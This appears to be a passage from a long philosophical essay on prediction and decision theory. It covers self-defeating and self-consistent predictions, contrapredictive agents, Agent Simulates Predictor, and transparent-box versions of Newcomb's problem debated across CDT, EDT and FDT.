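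The predictor can reduce the effect of private knowledge by keeping the categories secret or making them narrow. Someone who thinks of an apparently original argument for taking both boxes may then suspect that others in the same category have thought of it too. Neal is almost certain that a predictor with ordinary biographical facts and crude brain measurements could predict accurately enough for EDT and CDT to disagree about the typical participant. He is less sure that real participants, given all they know about themselves, could rationally believe that the stated accuracy applies to them. He calls this "ultimately an empirical question" and doubts that anyone will settle it, given the practical difficulties. His argument requires only that such a case be easy to imagine.

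Researchers could investigate part of the question fairly cheaply by asking people which way they lean at the start of a game with small stakes, giving them time to think, and comparing how often different kinds of people change their minds.

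## When the agent is told the prediction or works it out

Suppose the predictor scans the agent at nine o'clock, writes down "one box" and reads the prediction aloud to the agent at half past nine. The agent doesn't act until ten, so they still have half an hour to think. Their choice may now depend on what they heard, so the prediction can help cause or prevent the predicted act.

### Four ways to respond

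If there are two options, *A* and *B*, and the agent's response depends only on the prediction they hear, there are four possible responses:

| Response | On hearing "A" | On hearing "B" | Self-consistent predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do *A* | *A* | *A* | "A" |
| Always do *B* | *B* | *B* | "B" |
| Do as predicted | *A* | *B* | "A" and "B" |
| Do the opposite | *B* | *A* | None |

A self-consistent prediction stays true after the agent has learned it and reacted to it. If *f*(*P*) is what the agent does on hearing the prediction *P*, then *P* is self-consistent when *f*(*P*) = *P*. Three of the four responses allow at least one such prediction. The exception is the response of the contrapredictive agent, who does the opposite of any prediction they learn.

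A player who takes both boxes whatever prediction they hear makes the prediction "both boxes" true. The man in Damascus has good reason to be contrapredictive, because he survives if he goes where Death does not expect him.

With *n* options, there are *n*ⁿ possible responses, and (*n* − 1)ⁿ of them leave no self-consistent prediction. That is a quarter of the responses for two options, about 30% for three and close to 37% for very many. These figures give every possible response equal weight, but people may be far more likely to respond in some ways than in others.

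Contrapredictive agents are easy to build. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes a red light when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and a green light when someone feeds it "red". A few lines of code would do the same. The players in the pedal game were contrapredictive in a small way, because the red light meant that the computer expected a movement, and they lost points if they then pressed the pedal.

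### Why the prediction fails

Philosophers call the resulting problem the paradox of predictability. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce it to a short derivation. A predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper to predict which of two acts an agent will later perform, such as voting yes or no in a referendum. Let *P* be the number on the slip and *A* the number for the act the agent performs.

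1. The prediction succeeds only if *P* = *A*.
2. The agent learns *P* before acting.
3. An agent who learns *P* does the opposite, so *A* = not-*P*.
4. The predictor therefore needs a number for which *P* = not-*P*.

Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies the last equation. Learning more about the agent's brain or circuits would not help, because the equation would stay the same.

The outcome is still definite. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it fails to find a solution. Then it writes 0 and the agent performs act 1. Anyone who knows the set-up can foresee this, including the predictor. But the predictor cannot use this knowledge to write a correct prediction, because if it wrote 1 instead, the agent would perform act 0.

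Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by comparing a predictor inside the universe with one outside it. In a deterministic universe, the initial state *U*₀ and the laws fix both the prediction written on the slip of paper, *P* = *g*(*U*₀), and the act, *A* = *h*(*U*₀). An outside observer's prediction *P*\* is not an event in the universe and only has to satisfy *P*\* = *A*. This gives three equations in three unknowns, which the observer can always solve. A predictor inside the universe needs *P* = *A*, which gives three equations in only two unknowns. The first two equations already fix both *P* and *A*, so whether they match depends on the details of the case.

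To predict a single choice, a predictor doesn't have to be outside the universe. Someone who hears the prediction "one box" read out to a contrapredictive agent can write "both boxes" on another slip, seal it in an envelope and be right. Rummens and Cuypers similarly point out that calculating Jupiter's orbit has a tiny gravitational effect on Jupiter, which astronomers can ignore. The sealed prediction likewise has too little effect on the agent's choice to matter.

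Rummens and Cuypers also claim that when an act depends on the prediction of it, there will generally be no solution, and that people who do as predicted are an exception. This seems too strong. An agent who does the same thing whatever they hear can also be predicted correctly. Even with very many options, nearly two thirds of the possible ways of responding to predictions include at least one prediction that would come true if the agent heard it.

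Their claim is more convincing for long series of predictions. The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a man who reads a book containing his whole life story, including his future, without making any of it false. Such a book can exist only if every entry he reads in time to react to it is self-consistent. If his response to each of 20 entries were equally likely to be any of the four in the table, the chance that all 20 could be self-consistent would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

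None of this refutes determinism. The derivation assumes a deterministic universe, and the prediction fails because the agent responds to it in a way that follows the laws of that universe. The failed prediction doesn't establish free will either. Rummens and Cuypers point out that a mindless machine can defy every prediction, and that a person who freely helps a neighbour fix a shed may do what everyone expected.

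### What an early reading misses

The scan at nine o'clock measures which way the agent leans before they hear anything. It doesn't measure how they will react to an announcement at half past nine. Suppose people who hear a prediction defy it with probability *d* and otherwise comply. Then

accuracy = 1 − *d*.

The accuracy of an announced prediction doesn't depend on the scanner's reliability *r* or the agent's steadiness *k*. In the earlier example, with *r* at 0.9 and *k* at 0.8, a secret prediction was right 74% of the time. If the predictor announces it, accuracy rises to 90% when *d* is 0.1 and falls to 10% when *d* is 0.9. A predictor who ignored the scanner and announced a guess would be right just as often in each case.

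Many people would probably ignore the prediction. Suppose 70% ignore it, 20% comply and 10% defy it. If the three groups' early leans are equally steady, accuracy is 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.2 = 0.718. A better scanner can improve only the first term, which covers the people who ignore the prediction.

To do better, the predictor would have to read the agent's response *f*, which is what the agent would do on hearing each possible prediction. It could then announce a prediction that the agent would make true, if one exists. Suppose a scanner correctly reads the leans of 1,000 people, and 80% of those who ignore the announcement act on their lean.

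| Response to the announcement | People | Right if the predictor reads the lean | Right if the predictor reads the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 300 | 240 | 300 |
| Always take both boxes | 400 | 320 | 400 |
| Do as predicted | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Do the opposite | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 760 | 900 |

The best possible accuracy is one minus the share of people who defy the prediction. For the 200 who comply, the predictor effectively chooses what they do, so telling them "one box" is more like giving an instruction than making a forecast.

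Working out how a person would respond to a prediction is much harder than detecting their early inclination, because the predictor has to know how they would behave in a situation that has not arisen yet. A predictor with a detailed simulation of the person could run it once for each prediction it might announce. A predictor could also use a questionnaire to ask people how they would react, but they might be wrong about themselves.

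The agent's response may also depend on more than the prediction. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people often reject a prediction only under certain conditions, for example if they discover that the predictor is trying to manipulate them or that the prediction rests on an urge they would rather not have. They call the ability to respond in this way "take-it-or-leave-it control". Someone might comply when a friend says "you'll take one box" but refuse when a company selling the scanner says it. The predictor would then have to foresee both how the agent reasons and what the agent will learn about the predictor.

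### Announcing a probability

A predictor could announce a probability instead of a definite act. Let *g*(*p*) be the probability that the agent does *A* after hearing that the probability is *p*. The announcement is self-consistent if *g*(*p*) = *p*. The same definition works for groups, with *p* as the predicted share of people who will do *A*.

In 1954, Herbert Simon and, in a separate paper, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used this idea to answer the worry that published forecasts in social science must defeat themselves. If the response is continuous, so that small changes in the announced figure cause only small changes in behaviour, at least one self-consistent figure exists. The difference *g*(*p*) − *p* is at least 0 at *p* = 0, because *g* is at least 0, and at most 0 at *p* = 1, because *g* is at most 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal 0 for some *p* from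 0 to 1.

For example, suppose some voters abandon a candidate who looks too strong. When a pollster publishes a forecast that the candidate will get a share *p* of the vote, the candidate gets 0.8 − 0.4 × *p*. If the pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 56%. If the pollster publishes 56%, the candidate gets 57.6%. But a forecast of about 57.1% comes true, because it allows for the voters' reaction.

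A self-consistent probability may be of little use for predicting a single act. An agent might resist predictions by degrees, with *g*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, so that if they are told they will take one box with probability 0.9, they take it with probability 0.1. The only self-consistent probability is then 0.5. It is correct, but anyone who uses it to guess what the agent will do will be right half the time.

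Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) argued that agents can falsify statistical predictions as easily as definite ones. If the prediction is that they will choose from the first half of a list *r*% of the time, they can choose from it (100 − *r*)% of the time instead. But this again just reverses the prediction, and when *r* is 50 the two rates are equal, so the prediction comes true.

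A more abrupt response can leave no self-consistent figure. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell 2019) describes a rebel called Bob, who does something if he hears that the probability of his doing it is below 50%, and doesn't do it if he hears that the probability is 50% or higher. So *g*(*p*) is 1 when *p* is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Since *g*(*p*) is always 0 or 1, only those figures could be self-consistent, but Bob acts when he hears 0 and doesn't act when he hears 1.

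Scriven found the same problem in elections. Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote, but 10% of voters switch to the opponent if the candidate is forecast to win. Any forecast above 50% then leads to a result of 45%, while any other forecast leads to 55%, so no published figure comes true. If only 3% switched, a forecast of 52% would be correct. Scriven thought a sudden shift in votes at 50% was plausible because the predicted winner changes there.

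One could object that nobody's behaviour changes at an exact point. Suppose Bob's probability of acting falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the announced figure rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Then 0.5 is self-consistent, as the theorem guarantees. But an announcement of 0.505 would lower his probability to 0.25, so the predictor would need to know his response extremely precisely. Even a correct announcement of 0.5 would give no indication of whether he will act.

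A predictor can also have an incentive to announce a figure that isn't self-consistent. Suppose *g*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.6 × *p*, so that the agent partly goes along with what they hear. The self-consistent figure is 0.75. Suppose also that the predictor's penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − *p*)² if the agent acts and *p*² if not. Announcing 0.75 gives an average penalty of 0.1875. Announcing 1 makes the agent act with probability 0.9 and reduces the average penalty to 0.1. A predictor trying to minimise the penalty would therefore overstate the probability to make the agent easier to predict.

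### Working out the prediction unaided

Scriven argued that keeping a prediction secret doesn't always protect it, because the agent may be able to work it out alone. He supposed that the agent knows what information the predictor has, can calculate whatever follows from it before the deadline, and cares more about falsifying the prediction than about which option they get. For example, if two options are worth 5 and 8 to the agent when the predictor foresees them, a bonus of 4 for surprise is enough, because the worse option is then worth 9 as a surprise, while the better one is worth only 8 if foreseen.

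Suppose the information implies that the agent will do *A*, and that this is true. A rational predictor will then predict *A*. The agent can follow the same reasoning, so they know the prediction and do something else, which contradicts the assumption that they will do *A*. Scriven concludes that the information either implies nothing about the choice or implies something false. On his argument, keeping the prediction secret would not help, because there is no correct prediction to keep.

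He considers the objection that if we knew everything about a person, they would have to do what we predicted. He answers with an experiment on himself. Someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have said, so after ten rounds there is only about one chance in a thousand that none of them did. The experiment makes it hard to deny that people can defy announced predictions, though the box with two lights could pass it too.

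Scriven accepts that the predictor can win by knowing something that the agent doesn't realise the predictor knows. He adds that the predictor should save such information for when a lot is at stake, because using it may reveal it. A third person who watches the contest may also predict the outcome correctly, unless the agent wants to defy that person as well and knows what they know. But with only two options, the agent can't defy two people who predict opposite choices.

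In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's argument has a hidden premise, that the predictor and the agent can both have enough time to finish their calculations. How much time each needs depends on how much the other needs, because the predictor has to foresee the agent's calculation and the agent has to reproduce the predictor's. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to believe it.

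A toy version shows why the predictor and the agent might not both be able to finish. Suppose each can finish only if it can take at least one more step than the other. Then at most one can finish, because they can't each have more steps available than the other. For example, if the agent can take 1,000 steps, the predictor needs at least 1,001 to finish, but if the predictor can take 1,001, the agent needs at least 1,002.

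Lewis and Richardson therefore accept that for every predictor there could be an agent who escapes it, but they deny that one agent could escape every predictor, which is what Scriven needed. Scriven could suppose that the agent has unlimited time and postpones the choice until the calculation is done. But then the predictor could have unlimited time too, and neither would ever stop calculating unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all. Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

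Rummens and Cuypers answer that speed has nothing to do with the paradox. They consider a race in which the predictor secretly corrects its prediction, the agent discovers the correction and reacts, and so on. If each step takes time, the faster one wins, and one can always imagine a faster agent. If both are infinitely fast, the prediction switches back and forth forever. If only the predictor is infinitely fast, it wins by waiting until the agent has no time left to react, which hardly counts as predicting. The computer in the pedal game won many of its rounds in roughly this way. Rummens and Cuypers therefore require the predictor to commit to a prediction at a fixed time, early enough for the agent to respond.

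This answer works well when someone announces the prediction. The agent then only has to work out the opposite of what was announced, which a slow agent can do as well as a fast one. It is less convincing as a defence of Scriven. Rummens and Cuypers say it makes no real difference whether the agent hears the prediction or works it out, but an announcement spares the agent all the calculation that Lewis and Richardson worried about. Fixing the time of the prediction does not guarantee that an unaided agent can reproduce it by the deadline. So a contrapredictive agent defeats every predictor if told the prediction, but otherwise defeats only those whose calculation the agent can reproduce in time.

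An agent who knows the nine o'clock scanner's method and remembers which way they were leaning can easily work out its prediction. This is much harder if the predictor simulates the agent, because the agent would have to simulate a simulation of themselves.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

An agent who works out the prediction may act as predicted and still do badly. In April 2010, the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed an example that became known through an online forum as Agent Simulates Predictor. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is a program with far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent's program in detail, so it reasons in general terms from the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent, however, can simulate the predictor completely.

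The agent in the puzzle follows updateless decision theory, a relative of the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares defend. Such an agent normally takes one box, because it treats the prediction as depending on the output of its own decision procedure. But in this case:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out what it predicted.
2. The prediction now has a probability of 1, whichever act the agent considers.
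3. Taking both boxes therefore looks better by $1,000, and the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can foresee all this from what it knows about the agent, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. A program that followed the same theory but was too weak to simulate the predictor might have taken one box and received $1 million, so the extra computing power seems to have made the agent poorer.

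Of the four responses, this agent's is to take both boxes whatever it discovers, so "both boxes" is the only self-consistent prediction, and the predictor makes it. The puzzle also shows that a weak predictor can be right about a much stronger agent. Lewis and Richardson's race doesn't arise here because this agent, unlike theirs, doesn't want to escape the prediction.

Some forum members objected that the puzzle didn't specify what the predictor does if it reaches no conclusion. A later formal version resolves this by having the predictor search for a proof that the agent takes one box and fill the opaque box only if it finds one. The agent searches for a proof that one of its acts leads to the best payoff, then the next best, and so on.

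The result depends on which axioms the predictor and the agent use. If the predictor uses ordinary arithmetic and the agent uses standard set theory, the agent can prove that arithmetic never proves anything false. It can then prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will have filled that box, so it takes one box and gets $1 million. If they swap axioms, the agent can no longer prove that the predictor's conclusions are reliable, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

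This suggests that computing power alone doesn't hurt the agent. The agent has a proof connecting its act to the prediction only in the first case. The result is still awkward for a theory that aims to do well in Newcomb's problem. Someone who thinks taking both boxes is right anyway will see nothing wrong with the agent's reasoning, only bad luck in facing a predictor who could foresee it.

### Rival explanations

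No correct prediction of what the two-light box will do stays correct once it is fed into the box. Philosophers still disagree about why, especially when the predictor seems to know everything. In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knows all the forces and positions in nature and can calculate the whole future. If such an intelligence had to tell the box what the box would do, either the prediction would be wrong or the box would malfunction.

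Ismael's 2019 paper gives two answers. One is that nothing inside the universe could have the knowledge Laplace imagined. In Newtonian physics, a list of everything that has happened so far determines what happens next only if one adds that the list is complete, because something missing from it might interfere. No amount of observation can establish that nothing is missing. The problem is clearer in special relativity, where an event can influence what happens at a place only if light from the event could have reached that place in time. If the predictor speaks at 9:30 and the agent acts at 10:00, light that was 20 light-minutes away at 9:30 can influence the act but not the prediction.

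Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that the predictor does not need to know that its information is complete, because it could guess. Suppose it has in fact collected everything relevant, and it stops looking and hopes that nothing is missing. If it then calculates correctly, its prediction should be correct too, but the box will still falsify it. Dorst also imagines a small universe made of squares, like the board in John Conway's Game of Life, with clearly labelled edges, so that an inhabitant could survey all of it.

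Dorst defends a different explanation, which Ismael had proposed in the 2016 book *How Physics Makes Us Free* and later abandoned. It relies on Humeanism, the view that the laws of nature are the best summary of everything that ever happens, including in the future, and do not make things happen. Since the box's behaviour is part of what the laws summarise, the box can ensure that the predictor was wrong about the laws. Dorst admits that this works only if future events do not yet exist. Otherwise, there would already be a fact about the laws that the predictor could have guessed.

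The other answer in Ismael's 2019 paper requires much less metaphysics. Even a predictor with all the relevant facts cannot work out what the box will do without first working out its own prediction, because those facts determine which light comes on only through that prediction. As soon as the predictor settles on an answer, it changes the correct answer. This is essentially Rummens and Cuypers's explanation, and it applies equally to the scanner, which has very little information about the universe. Ismael adds that the same dependence can guarantee success. For example, if you ask a predictor what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be right.

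Victor Gijsbers instead traces the paradox to Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code, then runs forever if the answer is "halts" and halts if the answer is "runs forever". The first program would be wrong about the second. Takács reports in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Gijsbers concludes that even a predictor outside the universe that never communicates with the agent will fail if the agent can run the same procedure and then do the opposite of the result.

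This argument fits Scriven's agent, who has to calculate the prediction, better than it fits the box. Anyone who knows the box's input can tell what it will do without using Turing's theorem. An outside predictor could also predict Gijsbers's agent correctly by switching to a different procedure, because the agent couldn't find out about the change. According to Takács, Rummens has replied that the argument is an artificial construction with no bearing on human agents. It does seem to have little bearing on people choosing between boxes, but more on a program that has a copy of the predictor's code.

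Takács agrees with Gijsbers and goes further, arguing that the paradox refutes "scientific determinism". This follows only because Takács defines scientific determinism as the claim that a physical predictor could in principle calculate every event. The paradox doesn't refute determinism in the usual sense, which is the claim that earlier states and the laws fix later ones. Scriven also rejected the idea that determinism implies predictability. He thought one could explain a contrapredictive agent's choice exactly afterwards, even if nobody could have predicted it.

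Askell concludes that deliberation limits prediction. If an agent is free to choose, even someone with full information about the agent and the situation cannot always predict the choice, although the choice isn't random. In Askell's example, a machine predicts Bob's acts with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions, and then the researchers show him one. Three assumptions conflict: that the machine always predicts correctly, that Bob always does the opposite of the prediction he sees, and that one can put the machine and Bob together. People give up the first assumption in the halting problem, and usually the second in the story of the time traveller who tries to kill his own grandfather. For Bob, Askell is inclined to give up the first, and doubts that this should worry us much, since it may be unsurprising that predictions fail when they affect what they predict.

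That seems right, but deliberation isn't what makes an agent hard to predict. The two-light box is just as hard to predict, and it doesn't deliberate. Bob can deliberate for hours without lowering the machine's 99% accuracy, as long as nobody shows him the result.

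## Newcomb's problem when the prediction is already known

If both boxes are transparent, the agent can tell what the prediction was by looking. A million in the second box means the predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and an empty second box means the predictor predicted that the agent would take both.

When the agent already knows the prediction, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes. An agent who sees the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes instead of $1,000,000 by taking one, and an agent who sees an empty box gets $1,000 instead of nothing. CDT recommends both boxes even when the prediction is unknown. EDT recommends both here because an agent who has seen the million gives it a probability of 1 whichever act they consider.

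Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, recommends one box even to an agent who can see the million. Agents should choose as if they were fixing the output of their decision procedure wherever anyone runs it, including in the predictor's model of them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. An agent who follows FDT reasons like this:

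1. The predictor has worked out what my procedure does when it sees two full boxes.
2. If my procedure's output is "one box", the model's output was very probably the same, and the predictor filled the box.
3. If the output is "both boxes", the predictor very probably left it empty.
4. "One box" is therefore the better output.

With a predictor who is 99% accurate, agents who reason this way average about $990,000, while followers of CDT and EDT average $11,000. But the agent has to ask what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an output that it doesn't give, which is like asking what would follow if a sum had a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of this, and call it FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

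### The rule for filling the box

When the second box is opaque, "fill it if the agent will take one box" is a clear instruction. When it is transparent, the agent's choice may depend on what they see, and the predictor decides what they see. The instruction then has to specify which response the predictor should foresee. There are four ways an agent might respond, and the last two columns show what each one earns from a perfect predictor under two possible rules:

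| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Contents that match the act | Fill if the agent would take one on seeing it full | Fill if the agent would take one on seeing it empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | Full or empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | Neither | $0 | $1,001,000 |

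Nobody can follow the simple instruction with the agent in the last row, because that agent is contrapredictive. The instruction fails for a different reason in the third row, where the predictor will be right whatever it predicts.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the rule in the fourth column, in a version of the problem that comes from Drescher. The predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. This rule works for every agent because it depends on what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full, which may never happen. The predictor correctly foresees that the contrapredictive agent would take both full boxes, so it leaves one empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

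Under FDT, the right choice depends on which rule the predictor uses. With the rule in the last column, the best response is contrapredictive, so an FDT agent who sees the million should take both boxes.

FDT's recommendation also depends on how the prediction was made. A scanner that reads the agent's inclination at nine o'clock has not modelled what the agent would do on seeing a million dollars at half past nine. If the reading would have been the same whatever the agent's decision procedure would choose after seeing the money, FDT gives no reason to leave the $1,000, and all three theories recommend taking both boxes.

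### Whether to leave the thousand

Yudkowsky and Soares use an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to support taking one box. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if you are going to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once you are in the city, paying gains you nothing, so CDT and EDT both advise against it. If you know that you will follow that advice, you can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave you behind.

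Many people think a rational traveller would pay the driver. If the rescue is worth $1,000,000, the traveller's problem is the same as the transparent boxes, with the city in place of the full box. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people who would pay but would take both boxes are responding to how the stories are told. They point out that followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves in advance to take one box if they could. In their view, if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as if you had.

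Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, accepts that people who take one box after seeing the million end up richer, but still calls them "insane". Everyone can foresee that this predictor rewards insanity, but that doesn't make insanity rational. The blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* adds that comparing people's winnings shows who chose better only if they faced the same choice. Someone looking at a million and a thousand has different options from someone looking at nothing and a thousand. Similarly, if a host offered followers of CDT a five-star menu and followers of EDT only rotten rat meat or stale bread, the CDT followers' better dinners would not be evidence for CDT.

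Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that such a host rewards people for the theory they hold, while the predictor responds only to the act it foresees, and anyone can take one box, whatever their theory. This reply answers the dinner example but not the complaint about different options. The post concedes that neither side can say what counts as the same choice without assuming its own theory.

FDT has the most trouble with cases in which the predictor has plainly made a mistake. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, mentions such cases as a separate reason to doubt theories of this kind. Under the rule in the last column, a 99% accurate predictor will wrongly leave the box empty for one in a hundred agents who would take it alone. FDT requires those agents to take the empty box and leave the $1,000, although they can see that the predictor has failed. Someone might understandably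 want this disposition before the prediction is made, but it is much harder to see what taking the empty box achieves afterwards.

### Paying not to look

Suppose the second box is opaque again, but the agent may look inside before choosing. The predictor knew about this offer and predicts the agent's final choice with 90% accuracy. An agent who follows EDT will take one box if they don't look, but both boxes if they do, whatever is inside. The agent therefore expects $900,000 from not looking and $101,000 from looking, the same as from taking one box and both boxes in the standard problem at this accuracy.

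The agent would pay up to $799,000 to avoid learning the prediction. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a version in which the experimenters reveal the contents unless the agent pays them $1. A follower of EDT pays. A follower of CDT has no reason to, because looking changes neither the contents nor the decision to take both boxes.

This conflicts with a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which implies that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, because an informed agent can pick the best act for each possible answer instead of one act for all of them. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out that the theorem assumes each answer has the same probability whether or not the agent looks, and that this assumption fails here. For an agent who follows EDT, the probability that the box is empty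 is 0.1 if the agent takes one box without looking, and 0.9 if the agent looks.

If the predictor did not foresee the offer, the result is reversed. Suppose it predicted only what the agent would do without looking, as a scanner at nine o'clock might. The box is then full with probability 0.9 even if the agent looks, and

V(look) = 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 901,000.

Looking is now worth $1,000. EDT favours ignorance only when the prediction takes account of the look.

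Yudkowsky and Soares count it against EDT that its followers refuse to look, since followers of FDT never expect to lose by learning something. If the predictor is 90% accurate and predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, a follower of FDT who looks expects $900,100. The extra $100 comes from the 10% chance that the second box is empty, in which case the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

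But a CDT agent can also refuse free information. In another case from the post on Good's theorem, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would take without any evidence, and puts $1 in it. Someone who saw this offers you a note about which box holds the money, and you think the note is 90% reliable. Without the note, you can expect $1, because you will choose as the psychologist predicted. If you read it, you will take the box it names instead, for an expected 90 cents.

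Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* replaces Good's advice with a weaker rule: make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. Imagine a machine that takes one box or both depending on what is inside. A follower of EDT loses nothing by using it, because one of its settings is "one box in either case". Looking removes that option, since an agent who has seen the contents will take both boxes. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore find the $1 payment less troubling than other things EDT recommends, because the agent is paying to prevent a later choice that they now think is bad. By contrast, in Isaacs and Levinstein's own example, a prisoner pays to rig a warning light even though no later decision depends on it.

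### Arntzenius's argument and the evidentialist reply

Arntzenius thinks the change of preference is itself a fault. In his example, Mary faces a Newcomb problem with $10 in place of the million and $1 in place of the thousand. At 90% accuracy, EDT values taking one box at $9 and taking both at $2. Mary types her choice into a computer, then sees the contents of the boxes before anyone carries out her instruction. If she isn't certain she remembers what she typed, she can still ask which choice would be better news. Whatever she sees, EDT now values taking both boxes $1 more than taking one, and she knew beforehand that it would.

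Arntzenius proposes that learning something should never change a rational person's preferences in a way they could foresee. Your better-informed future self is like the imaginary friend who has seen inside the box, and you should follow that friend's advice. CDT satisfies this principle in Newcomb's problem, but EDT does not.

The blog post *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* reports Ahmed's reply, which is a counterexample to the principle. Suppose you can spend your money on armour for tomorrow's battle or on drink, and you care far more about surviving than about drinking. If a time traveller told you that you will die, the armour would be a waste of money, and if you were told that you will live, you wouldn't need it. You would prefer the drink whichever answer you heard, but it would be foolish to buy it without hearing one.

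The post argues that this example is unconvincing. If you hear that you will die and decide against the armour, you should expect to die from a blow that it would have stopped, so you can hardly be content with your decision. Anyone who would be content with it would probably also take one box, in which case the example will convince only people who already agree with Ahmed.

Arntzenius also describes a case in which followers of EDT predictably lose money. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Mary must bet on one team each time:

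| | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win it. If she will win, betting on the Red Sox pays $2 and betting on the Yankees pays $1. If she will lose, the Red Sox bet costs her $1 and the Yankees bet costs her $2. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox every time, and Mary loses an average of 70 cents a game. A follower of CDT ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

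Ahmed answers that the bets should be judged by the return Mary can foresee from the evidence she has when she bets. Once she knows that she will win, she can foresee that the Red Sox bet pays more. *Why ain'cha rich?* objects that this judges EDT by EDT's own standard. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, argue that the example averages over the wrong population of acts and is subtly incoherent.

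The result depends on the choice of population. Bets on the Red Sox do better among bets placed after the same announcement, but bets on the Yankees do better among all bets. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, people who take both boxes do better among those whose boxes have the same contents, but people who take one box do better among all players. An evidentialist can treat the cases differently because Mary has heard the announcement, while Newcomb's player has not seen the contents, so the defence of EDT depends on this ignorance.

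Weatherson gives another example, a signalling game in which EDT earns 42 units on average and one version of CDT earns 127. He concludes that evidentialists cannot consistently appeal to average winnings. The causalist in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* links money to rationality in a different way, concluding that the sign of a rational person is the wealth they create, not the wealth they have.

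### The bilking argument

Philosophers have used the bilking argument mainly against the idea that an effect can come before its cause. Suppose someone claims that a later act is correlated with an earlier state. A sceptic can test this by finding out about the state first and then trying to do the opposite of what the correlation predicts. If the sceptic succeeds, the correlation fails in those trials. If something always prevents the sceptic, the act was not freely available.

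Anyone who sees inside the boxes can try to defy the prediction. Suppose 500 boxes are full and 500 are empty after the nine o'clock scan, and 90% of the people in each group would act as predicted if they couldn't see inside. At half past nine, all 1,000 people look. If they all take both boxes, as CDT and EDT advise, the predictor is right only about the 500 with empty boxes, so its accuracy falls to 50%. If they all do the opposite of what was predicted, it falls to zero. Accuracy is still 90% among people who never look, so this doesn't show that the original correlation was an illusion.

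The philosopher Michael Dummett described a correlation of this kind in 1954. He imagined finding that whenever he said "Click!" before opening an envelope, the envelope never contained a bill. He thought that if he could find no ordinary explanation, it would be rational to keep saying "Click!", even though the letter was already written. In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) turn this into a Newcomb problem by making each "Click!" cost tuppence. Keeping the tuppence is better whatever the envelope contains, but people who pay it get no bills.

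Dummett accepted that if he had looked at the letter before saying "Click!", it would not have been a bill. But suppose he looks first and finds a bill. If he can still say "Click!", the regularity is broken, and if he can't, saying it was not entirely up to him. He can keep believing in both the regularity and his freedom only as long as he doesn't look first. Ahmed and Price draw on Dummett's work on this problem when they argue that the baseball example is incoherent. In that example, Mary hears whether she will win and is still supposed to be free to bet on either team.

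Price and Liu use Dummett's case to question the causal argument for taking both boxes. A causalist might define causes without reference to rational choice, for example by requiring them to come before their effects. It is then unclear why a rational person should care about causes in this sense when ignoring them pays better. Or the causalist might say that *A* causes *B* when doing *A* is a sensible way to get *B*. But then we have to know whether taking one box is sensible before we can say whether it causes the million.

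Price and Liu support this with an analogy from David Lewis's work on chance. You should normally be 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads. But if a reliable crystal ball shows it landing tails, Lewis thought you should trust the ball and bet on tails. The philosopher Ned Hall agrees about the bet but would say that the chance was not 50%. Neither would accept an even bet on heads just because the coin is fair. Price and Liu think people who take both boxes make a similar mistake by sticking to a rule about causes when they have better evidence of what will happen.

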